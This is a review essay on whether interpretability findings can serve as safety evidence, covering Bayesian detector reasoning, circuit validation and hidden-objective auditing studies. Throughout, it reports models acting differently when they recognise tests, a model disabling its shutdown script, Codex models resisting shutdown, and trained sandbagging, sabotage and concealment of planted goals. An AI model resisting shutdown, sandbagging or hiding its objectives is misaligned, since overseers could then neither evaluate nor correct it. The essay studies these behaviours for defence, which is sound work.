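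Nanda, Engels and colleagues take their main example of useful partial understanding from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers derived a direction for test awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had only a rough idea of how the model worked, but they had shown that the 0% was not reliable evidence of alignment. Nanda, Engels and colleagues acknowledge that such a direction might also contain ideas related to misbehaviour, so that subtracting it could itself cause misbehaviour, but they doubt that this happened here.

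In another case, the team explained a model's behaviour without needing to examine its internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro, working through maths problems in a test, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied. (Another group found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown.) Cases like this helped change the team's earlier view that internal methods were inherently more rigorous.

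Some researchers think the new policy is short-sighted. One commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. The team agrees that some of the field should keep doing open-ended research, but its members disagree about how much.

The team appears not to have reversed its position since. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, and that superposition was the wrong explanation for much of the earlier difficulty. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that Nanda disputes this. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction as Google DeepMind's. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that it has shifted from fully explaining networks towards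 work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One of its reasons is the growth of unwritten reasoning, because of which the method that worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro may not work for much longer.

### What an alarm and a clean reading are worth

Bayes' rule shows how much more a reviewer can learn from finding a problem than from failing to find one. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. An internal detector raises an alarm for 80% of models that have one, which is its sensitivity, and for 5% of models that don't. Then

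$$P(\text{hidden} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.05 \times 0.9} = 64\%,$$

$$P(\text{hidden} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.1}{0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.95 \times 0.9} \approx 2.3\%.$$

With a less sensitive detector, the clean reading loses most of its value:

| Sensitivity | False alarms | Probability after an alarm | Probability after a clean reading |
|---|---|---|---|
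| 80% | 5% | 64% | 2.3% |
| 30% | 5% | 40% | 7.6% |
| 30% | 1% | 77% | 7.3% |

An alarm from a detector that misses 70% of hidden objectives can still justify delaying a release. The absence of an alarm is very weak evidence that a model has no hidden objective, and reducing the detector's false alarms hardly strengthens that evidence.

An alarm from the 80% detector multiplies the odds of a hidden objective by 0.8/0.05, or 16, while a clean reading divides them by 0.95/0.2, or 4.75. An alarm is stronger evidence than a clean reading whenever a detector misses faults more often than it raises false alarms. A detector could in principle have the opposite pattern, and a reviewer who wants to support a claim that no hidden objective exists needs one that does. For one clean reading to lower the probability of a hidden objective from 10% to 0.1%, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would need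 a sensitivity above 99%.

An alarm also gives researchers something to investigate, which a clean reading does not. They can suppress the suspicious feature, see whether the model's behaviour changes, and work out whether the alarm was false. They often need to check, because the same alarm would raise the probability to only 14% if the reviewer had started at 1% instead of 10%.

All of this assumes that the reviewer knows the detector's sensitivity. Developers can estimate its false-alarm rate by running it on many ordinary models, provided that few of them have hidden objectives. To estimate sensitivity, they need models known to have a hidden objective, and the only such models are model organisms, in which researchers have planted one. An objective that developed by accident over months of training might leave quite different traces.

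Nanda, Engels and colleagues use model organisms but worry that researchers may end up studying quirks of how these models were made. In one exercise they cite, researchers had to find a hidden goal that colleagues had trained into a model. The researchers had a dataset that included some obviously suspicious training documents, so some of the successful methods amounted to a sophisticated text search. It is unclear whether these methods would work on a real case.

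Suppose a detector catches 80% of model organisms, but the reviewer thinks it is equally likely to catch 80% or only 30% of real hidden objectives. A clean reading then leaves a 5% probability of a hidden objective, more than double the 2.3% that the experiments suggested. Testing another thousand model organisms of the same kind would make the 80% estimate more precise but would not make the 30% rate any less likely.

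### Safety arguments with two legs

If no single method is good enough, it makes sense to use several. Nanda hopes that internal methods will supply a "de-correlated signal", meaning that their errors will differ from those of behavioural tests. Safety engineers have relied on the same idea for decades. The safety case for protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had two "legs", one based on the quality of the design process and the other on analysis and testing of the finished software.

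Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, calculated what a second leg adds. In their example, each leg has a 10% chance of resting on a false assumption, such as that the tests resemble real use. Even if its assumption is true, a 10% doubt remains because the evidence is limited. If they cautiously treat the safety claim as false whenever the assumption is, one leg gives 0.9 × 0.9, or 81% confidence. With two legs, the remaining doubt is at most

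$$a(1 - r) + r,$$

where $a$ is the 10% doubt from limited evidence and $r$ is the chance that both assumptions are false. (This cautiously assumes that two sound legs are no more convincing than one.) If $r$ is 1%, confidence rises to 89.1%. If $r$ is 5%, it rises to 85.5%. If the two assumptions always fail together, $r$ is 10% and the second leg adds nothing.

More testing can reduce $a$ but not $r$. Bloomfield and Littlewood also warn against assuming that different people will make different mistakes. For example, physicists around the world overestimated the accuracy of their measurements of constants such as the speed of light for more than a century.

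Littlewood and Wright's *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (2007) studies a two-legged argument that a piece of software fails less than once in a thousand uses. One leg is a long series of tests without a failure, and the other is a successful verification of the software against a written specification. Testing depends on an oracle, the procedure that decides whether each output is right, and verification depends on the specification. If engineers misunderstood what the software was for, they may have got both the oracle and the specification wrong.

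In one of their examples, either line of evidence alone leaves a 12% doubt about the claim, and both together leave 4.5%. That is an improvement, but multiplying the two doubts as if the lines were independent would have given 1.4%.

Littlewood and Wright also found that adding good news can reduce confidence:

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| Successful verification only | 96.6% |
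| 10,006 tests without a failure only | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.7% |

Either result supports the claim by itself, yet an imaginary assessor who has already seen the tests should become less confident on hearing about the verification. The assessor starts out believing that only about 1% of systems are perfect, that an imperfect system will almost never pass verification against a correct specification, and that every system will pass against a wrong one. A successful verification is therefore surprising, and a wrong specification would explain it, so the probability that the specification is wrong rises from 0.04% to 3.7%. The assessor also believes that if the specification is wrong, the oracle is almost certainly wrong too, so the 10,006 successful tests no longer provide much reassurance.

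In general, a second favourable result lowers confidence if

$$P(\text{passes second} \mid \text{unsafe, passed first}) > P(\text{passes second} \mid \text{safe, passed first}).$$

Littlewood and Wright found their example by using a computer to search through possible beliefs. They concede that some of these beliefs look unrealistic, and they take no position on whether real experts would ever be in this situation.

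### A model that passes a test and a probe

Now take a language model that passes a behavioural test for hidden objectives and then a linear probe for them. Suppose that each method catches 80% of hidden objectives and has a 5% false-alarm rate, with false alarms occurring independently. The reviewer starts at 10%, and the clean test reduces this to 2.3%. The value of the probe depends on how often it misses the objectives that the test missed:

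| Share of the test's misses that the probe also misses | Probability of a hidden objective after passing both |
|---|---|
| 20% (independent) | 0.5% |
| 60% | 1.5% |
| 95% | 2.3% |
| 100% | 2.4% |

If a concealing model passes the probe 95% of the time, the probe adds nothing, because a model with no hidden objective passes equally often. If a concealing model passes more often than that, a clean result slightly raises the probability of a hidden objective. The increase would be larger if honest models often set off the probe, for example when processing a novel that involves deception, while a concealing model never did. With a 30% false-alarm rate and a concealing model that always passes, a clean result would raise the probability from 2.3% to 3.2%.

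There is good reason to expect the behavioural test and the probe to miss some of the same models. If researchers record activations for the probe during the behavioural test, a model that recognises the test can undermine both methods. If they developed both methods on the same model organisms, both may miss an objective that arose in some other way. Before counting the probe as a second line of evidence, a developer should therefore measure how often it catches model organisms that fool the test, rather than rely on its overall sensitivity.

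Developers can also design the lines of evidence to fail in different ways. They could run the probe on activations from real use, or repeat the test while suppressing the model's awareness that it is being tested, as Anthropic did. Some ways to vary the evidence don't require access to the model's internals. Nanda suggests editing a model's written reasoning so that the model appears to have concluded it is not being tested, or questioning many copies separately and looking for inconsistencies.

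A result can also be so good that it casts doubt on the test. In another of Littlewood and Wright's examples, 17,921 tests without a failure reduce confidence from 99.6% to 66.8%, because a broken oracle becomes a likely explanation. Sonnet 4.5's 0% was a real result of roughly this kind, and Anthropic was right to treat it as a reason to examine the test.

### Too low a bar, or too much credit?

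Critics who want complete explanations can object that these numbers are far too weak for severe risks. Even the independent case leaves a 0.5% chance of a hidden objective, and nobody would certify an aircraft at that level of risk. Barez and colleagues also list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety. A developer with several favourable results may be more tempted to release a model than a developer with one.

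Nanda largely accepts the first point. If high reliability is out of reach, people can refrain from building superintelligence, hope that less capable AI systems find better methods through research, or "roll the dice". But Nanda expects the first transformative systems to be much easier to evaluate and control than superintelligence, and thinks that even unreliable detection makes deception riskier for a model. This is a good argument for using partial evidence, but a developer cannot use it to decide how much evidence is enough. A reviewer would have to set that threshold separately, based on how bad the failure would be and whether anyone could reverse it.

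Other critics think internal findings already get too much credit. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* argues that other methods would probably achieve the goals of interpretability better, especially guarding against deception. A commenter on Nanda's post would rather put the effort into controls that still work when a model is deceptive, and doubts that evidence from internals alone would convince other people that a model was scheming.

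The Gemini case supports these critics, since the researchers solved it by reading and prompting. But the Sonnet case counts against them, because Nanda, Engels and colleagues could not think of a method they expected to work better than altering the activations. The critics' position has also weakened as models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey notes that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Limits on what a model can do remain useful, but reviewers who rely on reading its reasoning will increasingly need other evidence.

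That need does not make the internal methods more accurate. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend validating mechanistic indicators before treating them as measures of safety. They also recommend reporting different kinds of evidence separately instead of combining them into one score. A reviewer who sees the test and the probe side by side can at least ask whether they share an assumption.

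## Does a mechanistic explanation describe the model truly?

A circuit or a probe adds to a safety argument only if it describes what the model does. The pneumonia graphs do this by construction, because the model's prediction is the sum of the 56 terms they show. A circuit diagram of a language model is a separate description that researchers write afterwards, and it can be wrong. They test it by intervening on the network and checking whether it responds as the description predicts.

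### Two ways to score an explanation

Much of this work uses a single task on GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given "Amara and Ben went to the bakery, and Ben handed the bread to", the model should continue with "Amara". In 2023 Wang and colleagues published a circuit for this task that contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which carry information from one word to another.

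To test whether such a circuit is enough, researchers ablate everything outside it, which means overwriting the other components' activations with stand-in values. They then measure $m$, the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. The circuit's faithfulness under ablation is the share of the normal preference that survives:

$$F = \frac{m(\text{circuit only}) - m(\text{everything ablated})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{everything ablated})}.$$

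If the preference is 4.0 in the whole model, 3.3 with only the circuit intact and 0.5 with everything ablated, faithfulness is 2.8/3.5, or 80%.

This score measures how much of the behaviour a set of components can produce, but not what each component does. Researchers test claims about the steps of a proposed algorithm with interchange interventions, a form of activation patching. They patch only the activations thought to hold one intermediate result and check whether the model's answer changes as the algorithm predicts.

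A network might read four letters and answer yes if both pairs match or neither does. The proposed algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. On A A B C, only the first pair matches, so the answer is no. On D E F F, the first pair doesn't match. Researchers might think that three particular units hold the result for the first pair. If so, copying those units' activations from the D E F F run into the A A B C run should make the network treat both pairs as unmatched and answer yes.

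Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps on which the network $N$ and the algorithm $A$ give the same answer:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[N(b_i \leftarrow s_i) = A(b_i \leftarrow s_i)\big].$$

Here $b_i$ is the input under test, $s_i$ is the input that supplies the swapped value, and the bracket equals 1 if the answers agree and 0 otherwise. Agreement on 90 of 100 swaps gives an IIA of 90%. With only two possible answers, though, copying activations that have no effect could score about 50%.

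### How a high score can mislead

Faithfulness depends heavily on the stand-in values. Wang and colleagues' circuit scored 87% when they used averages over similar sentences. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies*, part of an online framework for judging claims about circuits, reports that Miller and colleagues (2024) got less than 50% for the same circuit with other kinds of ablation. An average over similar sentences keeps whatever those sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name should come next, so it may raise the circuit's score. Activations copied from another sentence carry that sentence's details and may lower the score. Neither choice is the correct one, so a reviewer who reads "87% faithful" needs to know which values the researchers used.

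How well an explanation scores also depends on the baseline. Researchers often judge a sparse autoencoder by replacing a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them and measuring the rise in the model's loss, its average penalty for wrong predictions. They compare this with the rise when they replace the activations with zeros. Suppose the loss is normally 2.0, and becomes 2.3 with the reconstruction and 12.0 with zeros. The autoencoder has then recovered 1 − 0.3/10, or 97%, of the loss. But zeros damage the model so badly that almost any reconstruction would score well against them. If replacing the activations with their averages gave a loss of 5.0, the same autoencoder would score 90% against that baseline.

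Averaging over prompts can hide errors that cancel out. If the whole model's preference is 4.0 on every prompt, and the circuit's is 8.0 on half of them and zero on the rest, both averages are 4.0. The circuit would then score 100% even though it cannot tell the names apart on half the prompts. A score can also be negative. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a software toolkit for this work, keeps the minus sign because it shows that the circuit did worse than the baseline and is not a measurement error.

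An intervention can even produce the predicted effect through a route that the model doesn't normally use. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) reports that Makelov and colleagues identified this "interpretability illusion" in 2024. For example, a pneumonia network might have a unit 3 that tracks asthma but doesn't affect the output, and a unit 5 that could affect the output but never varies in normal use. A direction that combines the two units will track asthma because of unit 3, and patching along it will change the prediction because of unit 5. Researchers could conclude that the direction carries information about asthma to the output, although the undisturbed network uses neither unit for this.

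### Many explanations for one network

Even if an explanation gets a perfect score by fair methods, other explanations might too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for alternative explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. They trained it to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one input is true. Several combinations of simpler steps compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and accept either.

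Méloux and colleagues listed every circuit in the network that gives the right answers by itself, and found 85. For each circuit, they looked for ways to interpret its units as logical steps consistent with their activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 explanations in total. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for places in the network where each might be implemented. They found 159 placements with a perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm.

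The numbers grew with the network:

| Search | Median with hidden layers of 2 units | Median with hidden layers of 5 units |
|---|---|---|
| Find circuits, then interpret them | 38 | 910,000 |
| Choose algorithms, then locate them | 8 | 3,700 |

These medians exclude networks where the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

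The totals overstate the disagreement somewhat, because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they differ only in where they locate the same algorithm. XOR is also unusually easy to fit, with only four possible inputs apart from the added noise. When they trained networks to compute several functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions. A language model computes far more functions than that, which might rule out many explanations, but it also has vastly more components that could form alternative ones. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues reasonably ask anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale to show why.

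*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) looked for the problem in GPT-2 small, using the task with the two names. Circuit discovery software lets users choose settings such as the kind of ablation, the measure of success and the size of circuit to accept. Mahale took every option from published work, fixed the analysis plan in advance and ran 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. Mahale then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into the kind of statement a company might file under the EU's AI Act, such as "the behaviour depends on a few components in late layers".

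Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement (41%) located the behaviour in early layers, and the next most common (28%) in late layers. Mahale's loosest standard for filing such a statement would have required 80% of the combinations to lead to the same one.

Part of this disagreement comes from comparing circuits of very different sizes. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of its connections, but by this measure a ten-connection circuit entirely inside a thousand-connection one shares just 1%. The fairest comparison uses circuits of equal size and considers only whether they point to early, middle or late layers. These circuits still disagreed 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits of the same sizes. Circuit discovery therefore found something real, but less than one would want in a document meant to settle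 how a system works. These results cover one task on one old, small model, and Mahale makes no claim about larger models.

Similarly, a reviewer who goes through a dictionary of features entry by entry is reading one of several possible lists. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, cite an experiment in which Leask and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders of different sizes on the same model. About a third of the features in a larger dictionary were missing from a smaller one, and features in the larger dictionary were often combinations of features in the smaller one.

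### Networks that have learned nothing

Drug trials use placebos to find out how much patients would improve without the drug. The equivalent for an interpretability method is a network with random weights. If the method's explanations score as well on that network as on the trained one, a high score is no evidence that the method has found something the trained network learned.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) ran this check on interchange interventions in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. An intermediate result is rarely stored in a few convenient units, so researchers usually train a map that rearranges the activations to put the result in a known place. They swap the values there and then undo the rearrangement. Most researchers allow only linear maps, which in effect rotate the activations. The underlying theory does not require this, and some concepts do seem to be stored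 in more complicated ways.

Sutter and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task if there is no limit on the map. The main assumptions are that each layer keeps enough information to identify the input exactly, and that for every possible answer, some setting of each layer's activations produces it. Roughly, a powerful enough map can work out the inputs from the activations, calculate the algorithm's answer, and write in activations that produce that answer. Because the map is then running the algorithm itself, we learn nothing about the network from a perfect IIA.

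Their experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. On the two-names task, flexible maps reached an IIA of 100% on language models with random weights. They also matched the algorithm to trained models too small to have learned the task, though less closely. On the matching-pairs task, a flexible map scored over 80% on a small random network. In practice, though, the maps could not fit one algorithm, which copies the first item before doing anything else. It stayed near 50% with every kind of map, probably because the maps were still not powerful enough.

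Two results suggest how to detect a map that performs the computation itself instead of finding it in the model. When Sutter and colleagues tested the maps on names absent from the maps' training data, accuracy fell sharply. And as one language model learned the task, the IIA of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's performance, while the most flexible map scored nearly 100% from the start of training. Researchers can therefore require that maps be simple and be tested on unfamiliar inputs. But a linear map can miss information that the model stores nonlinearly, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. The step-by-step checks of Palumbo and colleagues also depend on a translation between activations and symbols, so a reviewer should ask how much of the computation the translation itself performs.

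Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same control to sparse autoencoders. They compared trained models from Pythia, a family of open language models, with versions whose weights were random, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One language model wrote a label for each feature. The same model then read the label beside passages with some words marked, and judged whether those words activate the feature. A label scores well if these judgments are correct.

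In the largest model, labels for the random versions scored about as well as labels for the trained one, but the gap was larger in the smaller models. As a further control, Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random code every time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance.

This control helps to explain the result, because a random network still receives the same code each time the word "asthma" appears and passes on a recognisable pattern. An autoencoder can learn a feature for that pattern, and the label "the word asthma" will be correct. In the trained models, but not the random ones, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that the usual scores cannot show that an autoencoder has found something learned, not that autoencoders find nothing in trained models.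 A developer who presents a dictionary as evidence should also report the score for a random network.

### How much of a large model researchers can explain

The networks in these experiments are small by current standards. The best-known attempt to explain a commercial model is Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, March 2025). It studies Claude 3.5 Haiku with attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another and the answer on a single prompt. The researchers drew these graphs using a replacement model, which imitates Haiku's internal computation with features that people can label. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku activated features for Texas and then for Austin. In an interchange intervention, the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, and the answer changed to Sacramento,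 as it should if the explanation is right.

The researchers got satisfying insight from the graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, they said they had captured only a small part of the mechanism. Each graph contains error terms for what the replacement model fails to reproduce, and the method does not explain why the original model attends to one word more than another.

The figure is the share of prompts with explanations the team judged "satisfying", and the team also chose the prompts, so a validator cannot read it as "a quarter of the model". The unexplained prompts may matter more than the explained ones, because a request that a model answers in an unusual way could be both more worrying and harder to trace. Cammarata's claim in October 2026 that researchers can now understand most neurons, which Nanda disputes, is about individual neurons rather than answers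 to prompts. Someone could know what every neuron responds to and still not know how thousands of them combine to produce one answer.

### Matching claims to evidence

Several groups have proposed rules for what researchers may conclude from these experiments. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, borrow a ladder of three kinds of causal question from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their running example is a model's refusal of harmful requests:

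| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Activations in a layer predict refusal | Refusal is decodable from that layer | Whether the layer helps cause refusal |
| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Intervening there has an effect under the tested conditions | Whether this is the only mechanism, or works against new attacks |
| On one prompt where the model complied, a particular change would have made it refuse | A conclusion about that prompt | Whether the same holds for other prompts |

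Joshi and colleagues consider claims of the third kind especially hard to verify. Verification seems easier in a network than in a patient, since researchers can rerun the same prompt with one activation altered. But they still have to decide what to hold fixed, because if other components adjust to the change, the result will depend on whether the researchers let them.

A feature's label needs its own evidence. If the honest answers in a probe's training data are also formal, the probe may detect formality rather than honesty, and its accuracy on similar data will not reveal this. Joshi and colleagues recommend testing the label on data where one property occurs without the other.

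In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared wording with evidence for 186 claims from 50 papers. For 53.5% of the claims they could score, the wording could suggest a stronger conclusion than the method supports, such as calling a circuit "the" circuit when others might work as well. The figure falls to 47% with a more lenient reading of such phrases. Language models did most of the classification, and people checked 12 of the papers against the originals. Joshi and colleagues warn against using the figure to call the findings themselves unreliable, but a validator who reads only the abstract may well get the stronger claim from it.

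Lin and Liu want researchers to state their identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for a result to support a causal claim. In a patching experiment, for example, the patch must not have activated a dormant route. Economists normally explain at the start why their data can support a causal conclusion, and readers can then challenge the explanation. Lin and Liu ask for a numbered list of assumptions, a test of at least one, and an account of how the conclusion would change if the assumptions failed.

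Lin and Liu audited 30 interpretability papers and found no section devoted to such assumptions. However, the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could have missed a section in the body of a paper. A smaller audit searched the main text of ten papers and found no dedicated section in any of them, though six discussed their assumptions in part. Lin and Liu chose those ten papers deliberately and one person coded them, so the audit shows that the omission occurs in prominent work but not how common it is.

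### Grading a finding

The Mechanistic Validity framework, whose pages name no authors, sorts claims about circuits into five tiers. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* sets out what each tier requires, in addition to the requirements of the tiers below it:

| Tier | Main requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | A precise, testable claim and at least one measurement | Features from sparse autoencoders |
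| Causally suggestive | Disrupting the mechanism harms the behaviour more than disrupting random components of the same number | The 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small |
| Mechanistically supported | The mechanism can produce the behaviour by itself, and disrupting it has much less effect on other behaviour | See below |
| Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions agree, and the result holds for new kinds of prompt or another model size | The circuit that copies "Okafor" after "Doctor" |
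| Validated within scope | Researchers can account for every component, and have confirmed a new numerical prediction | The network that adds numbers modulo 113 |

The framework also has two verdicts outside the tiers: "underdetermined", when the evidence fits several explanations about equally well, and "disconfirmed", when the evidence contradicts the claim. It doesn't use an overall score. Instead, a claim's weakest kind of evidence limits how high it can be placed, because strong evidence of one kind should not make up for a complete lack of another.

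The tiers give a validator a useful vocabulary, but assigning them takes judgement. For example, GPT-2 has a circuit that completes phrases such as "from 1732 to 17" with a later year. One of the framework's pages gives this circuit as an example of the third tier, and another puts it in the second. If the same circuit can be placed in two tiers within the framework itself, a developer and an outside reviewer could easily disagree about a circuit on which a release depends.

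Other proposals have similar limits. Barez and colleagues recommend judging methods on five dimensions, including faithfulness, completeness and stability, but concede that any pass mark may be arbitrary and that measuring all five may be impractical in large studies. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) offers a checklist for claims about small circuits and a tool that uses a language model to look for the required evidence in a written explanation. The tool could catch a missing control, but not one that the researchers ran badly.

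### Does a validator need the one true explanation?

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that one explanation can be truer than another, although the results on uniqueness might suggest otherwise. They argue that a trained network contains implicit explanations that researchers can extract, so explanatory faithfulness is well defined. Because the network computes its answer in stages, researchers can compare an explanation with those stages as well as with the final output. An explanation that matches the output but not the stages is less faithful, whatever its intended use.

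This is a good answer to the objection that faithfulness is just a matter of taste. But a well-defined measure can still produce ties, and in the XOR network it produces tens of thousands. The comparison also requires a translation between the explanation's terms and the network's activations, and Sutter and colleagues showed the consequences of leaving that translation unrestricted. Simplicity can break some ties, but Méloux and colleagues found that it did not single out one explanation in their experiments.

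They also consider a more relaxed view, on which an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the model. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, describe the world differently but make identical predictions, so an engineer can use either. In the dispute over dormant pathways, Wu and colleagues defended their method partly by arguing that its explanations still allow prediction and control, even if they misdescribe the route the model normally uses.

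For a validator, that defence holds only under conditions where someone has tested the predictions. An explanation that fits every tested intervention but does not describe the model's normal mechanism has the same weakness as a good back-test, and could fail in the next recession. Joshi and colleagues make the same objection to pragmatic interpretability. They argue that success on a stand-in task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on that task but fail on the real problem.

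Using an explanation to repair a model is even more demanding. Deleting the asthma graph fixed the pneumonia model because no other term used asthma in the same way. In a network, two circuits may each be able to produce the same bad behaviour, and if a developer disables one, the other may take over. A faithfulness score for the first circuit gives no information about the second. A validator therefore needs to know whether other circuits can produce the behaviour, but doesn't need a unique explanation.

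An explanation usually doesn't have to be the one true account to be useful for validation, as long as it correctly predicts the effects of interventions, including on unfamiliar inputs, and the validator knows which rival explanations would predict something different in the intended use. For example, Mechanistic Validity discusses a circuit researchers found that completes the documentation of Python functions. The circuit might track which variable is which or copy whatever stands at a certain position, and the existing patching results fit both explanations. If the variables always come in the same order, a validator doesn't need to know which explanation is right, but if users can reorder them, the two predict different answers, and someone should test that case before relying on either.

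## Do internal methods find faults that testing misses?

Even a true finding about a model's internals may add nothing to a review if ordinary testing would have revealed the same fault. To compare the two kinds of method, researchers usually plant a fault in a model and ask people or an AI agent to identify it. Because the researchers know what the fault is, they can record who finds it and with which tools.

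### Who found the planted objective

The best-known contest of this kind comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., March 2025). Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it believed reward models would rate highly. A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers during training, and it can have quirks that have nothing to do with good answers. They trained Haiku on documents about supposed quirks, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, then trained it to exploit some of them and to deny having any such goal. Haiku also exploited quirks it had only read about, so it had learned something more general than a list of habits. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) consider this one of the strongest checks in the literature that a model had learned a planted goal.

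Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three teams had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages, and failed. Because the fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, the comparison cannot show how much each contributed, although Seth and Sankarapu count the result as a success for interpretability tools. The winning teams used sparse autoencoders, prompting tricks and searches of the training data, which contained documents describing the quirks the model exploited. To separate the two contributions, Marks and colleagues would have needed a team with only the weights and another with only the data. Even then, one team of each kind would be a very small sample.

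One prompting trick was to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The model had learned to keep its goal out of its replies, but not necessarily out of messages it wrote as someone else. This trick requires control over the conversation format but no access to activations, so a tester with slightly more than ordinary access might also have found the objective. The contest is good evidence that auditors with generous access can uncover a concealed goal, but it only weakly supports the claim that they need to look at activations to do so.

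Behavioural auditing alone can find serious faults if the model doesn't hide them. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated tester ran conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and a human auditor had two hours to review the results. The auditor classified all five models correctly. The automated tester's reports identified only one of the three saboteurs, because they averaged the incriminating transcripts with thousands of others. This was an easy case because the saboteurs weren't trained to conceal anything, and one wrote in its reasoning that its "actual hidden goal is to sabotage Anthropic".

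Concealment makes faults much harder to find with either kind of method. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a contest in which investigators tried to identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests. The sandbagging models imitated weaker models unless the prompt contained a password. With limited time, the investigators classified one of five models correctly, and two of five when they could also train the models. Probes showed promise, but the investigators had so much trouble interpreting, calibrating and validating them that they did not trust the results. A cruder method, training on a single correct demonstration, worked better for removing the fault. It restored every sandbagging model to full performance without anyone having to understand the model's activations.

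### AuditBench

Contests between human teams are hard to repeat because people who know the answer cannot compete again, so in 2025 Anthropic built an AI agent to investigate instead. In one example from Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, the agent used interpretability tools to hypothesize that a model recommended bottled water too often, then tested this.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, ran such an agent on 56 models instead of one. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some invent citations when asked about AI safety, for instance, and others subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers made four models for each behaviour by combining two ways of planting it, from example conversations or from fictional documents describing it, with two ways of training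 the model not to confess. Of the two ways of preventing confessions, the one that penalised them directly worked better.

The agent could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was correct. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each model and tool.

| Extra tool | Kind | Success rate |
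|---|---|---|
| None | Behavioural | 35.5% |
| Helper model writes raw text for the model to continue | Behavioural | 58.0% |
| Helper model has it write the user's messages | Behavioural | 53.2% |
| Helper model writes the first words of its replies | Behavioural | 51.6% |
| Summaries from an automated red-teaming tool | Behavioural | 30.9% |
| Adding an "honesty" direction to its activations | Internal | 22.3% |

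Much of the top three tools' success comes from the helper model, which writes many varied prompts and returns all the results. Without it, the same techniques did no better than plain chat.

None of the five internal tools matched the best behavioural ones. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. Steering towards honesty was particularly harmful because steered models often claimed to have faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these.

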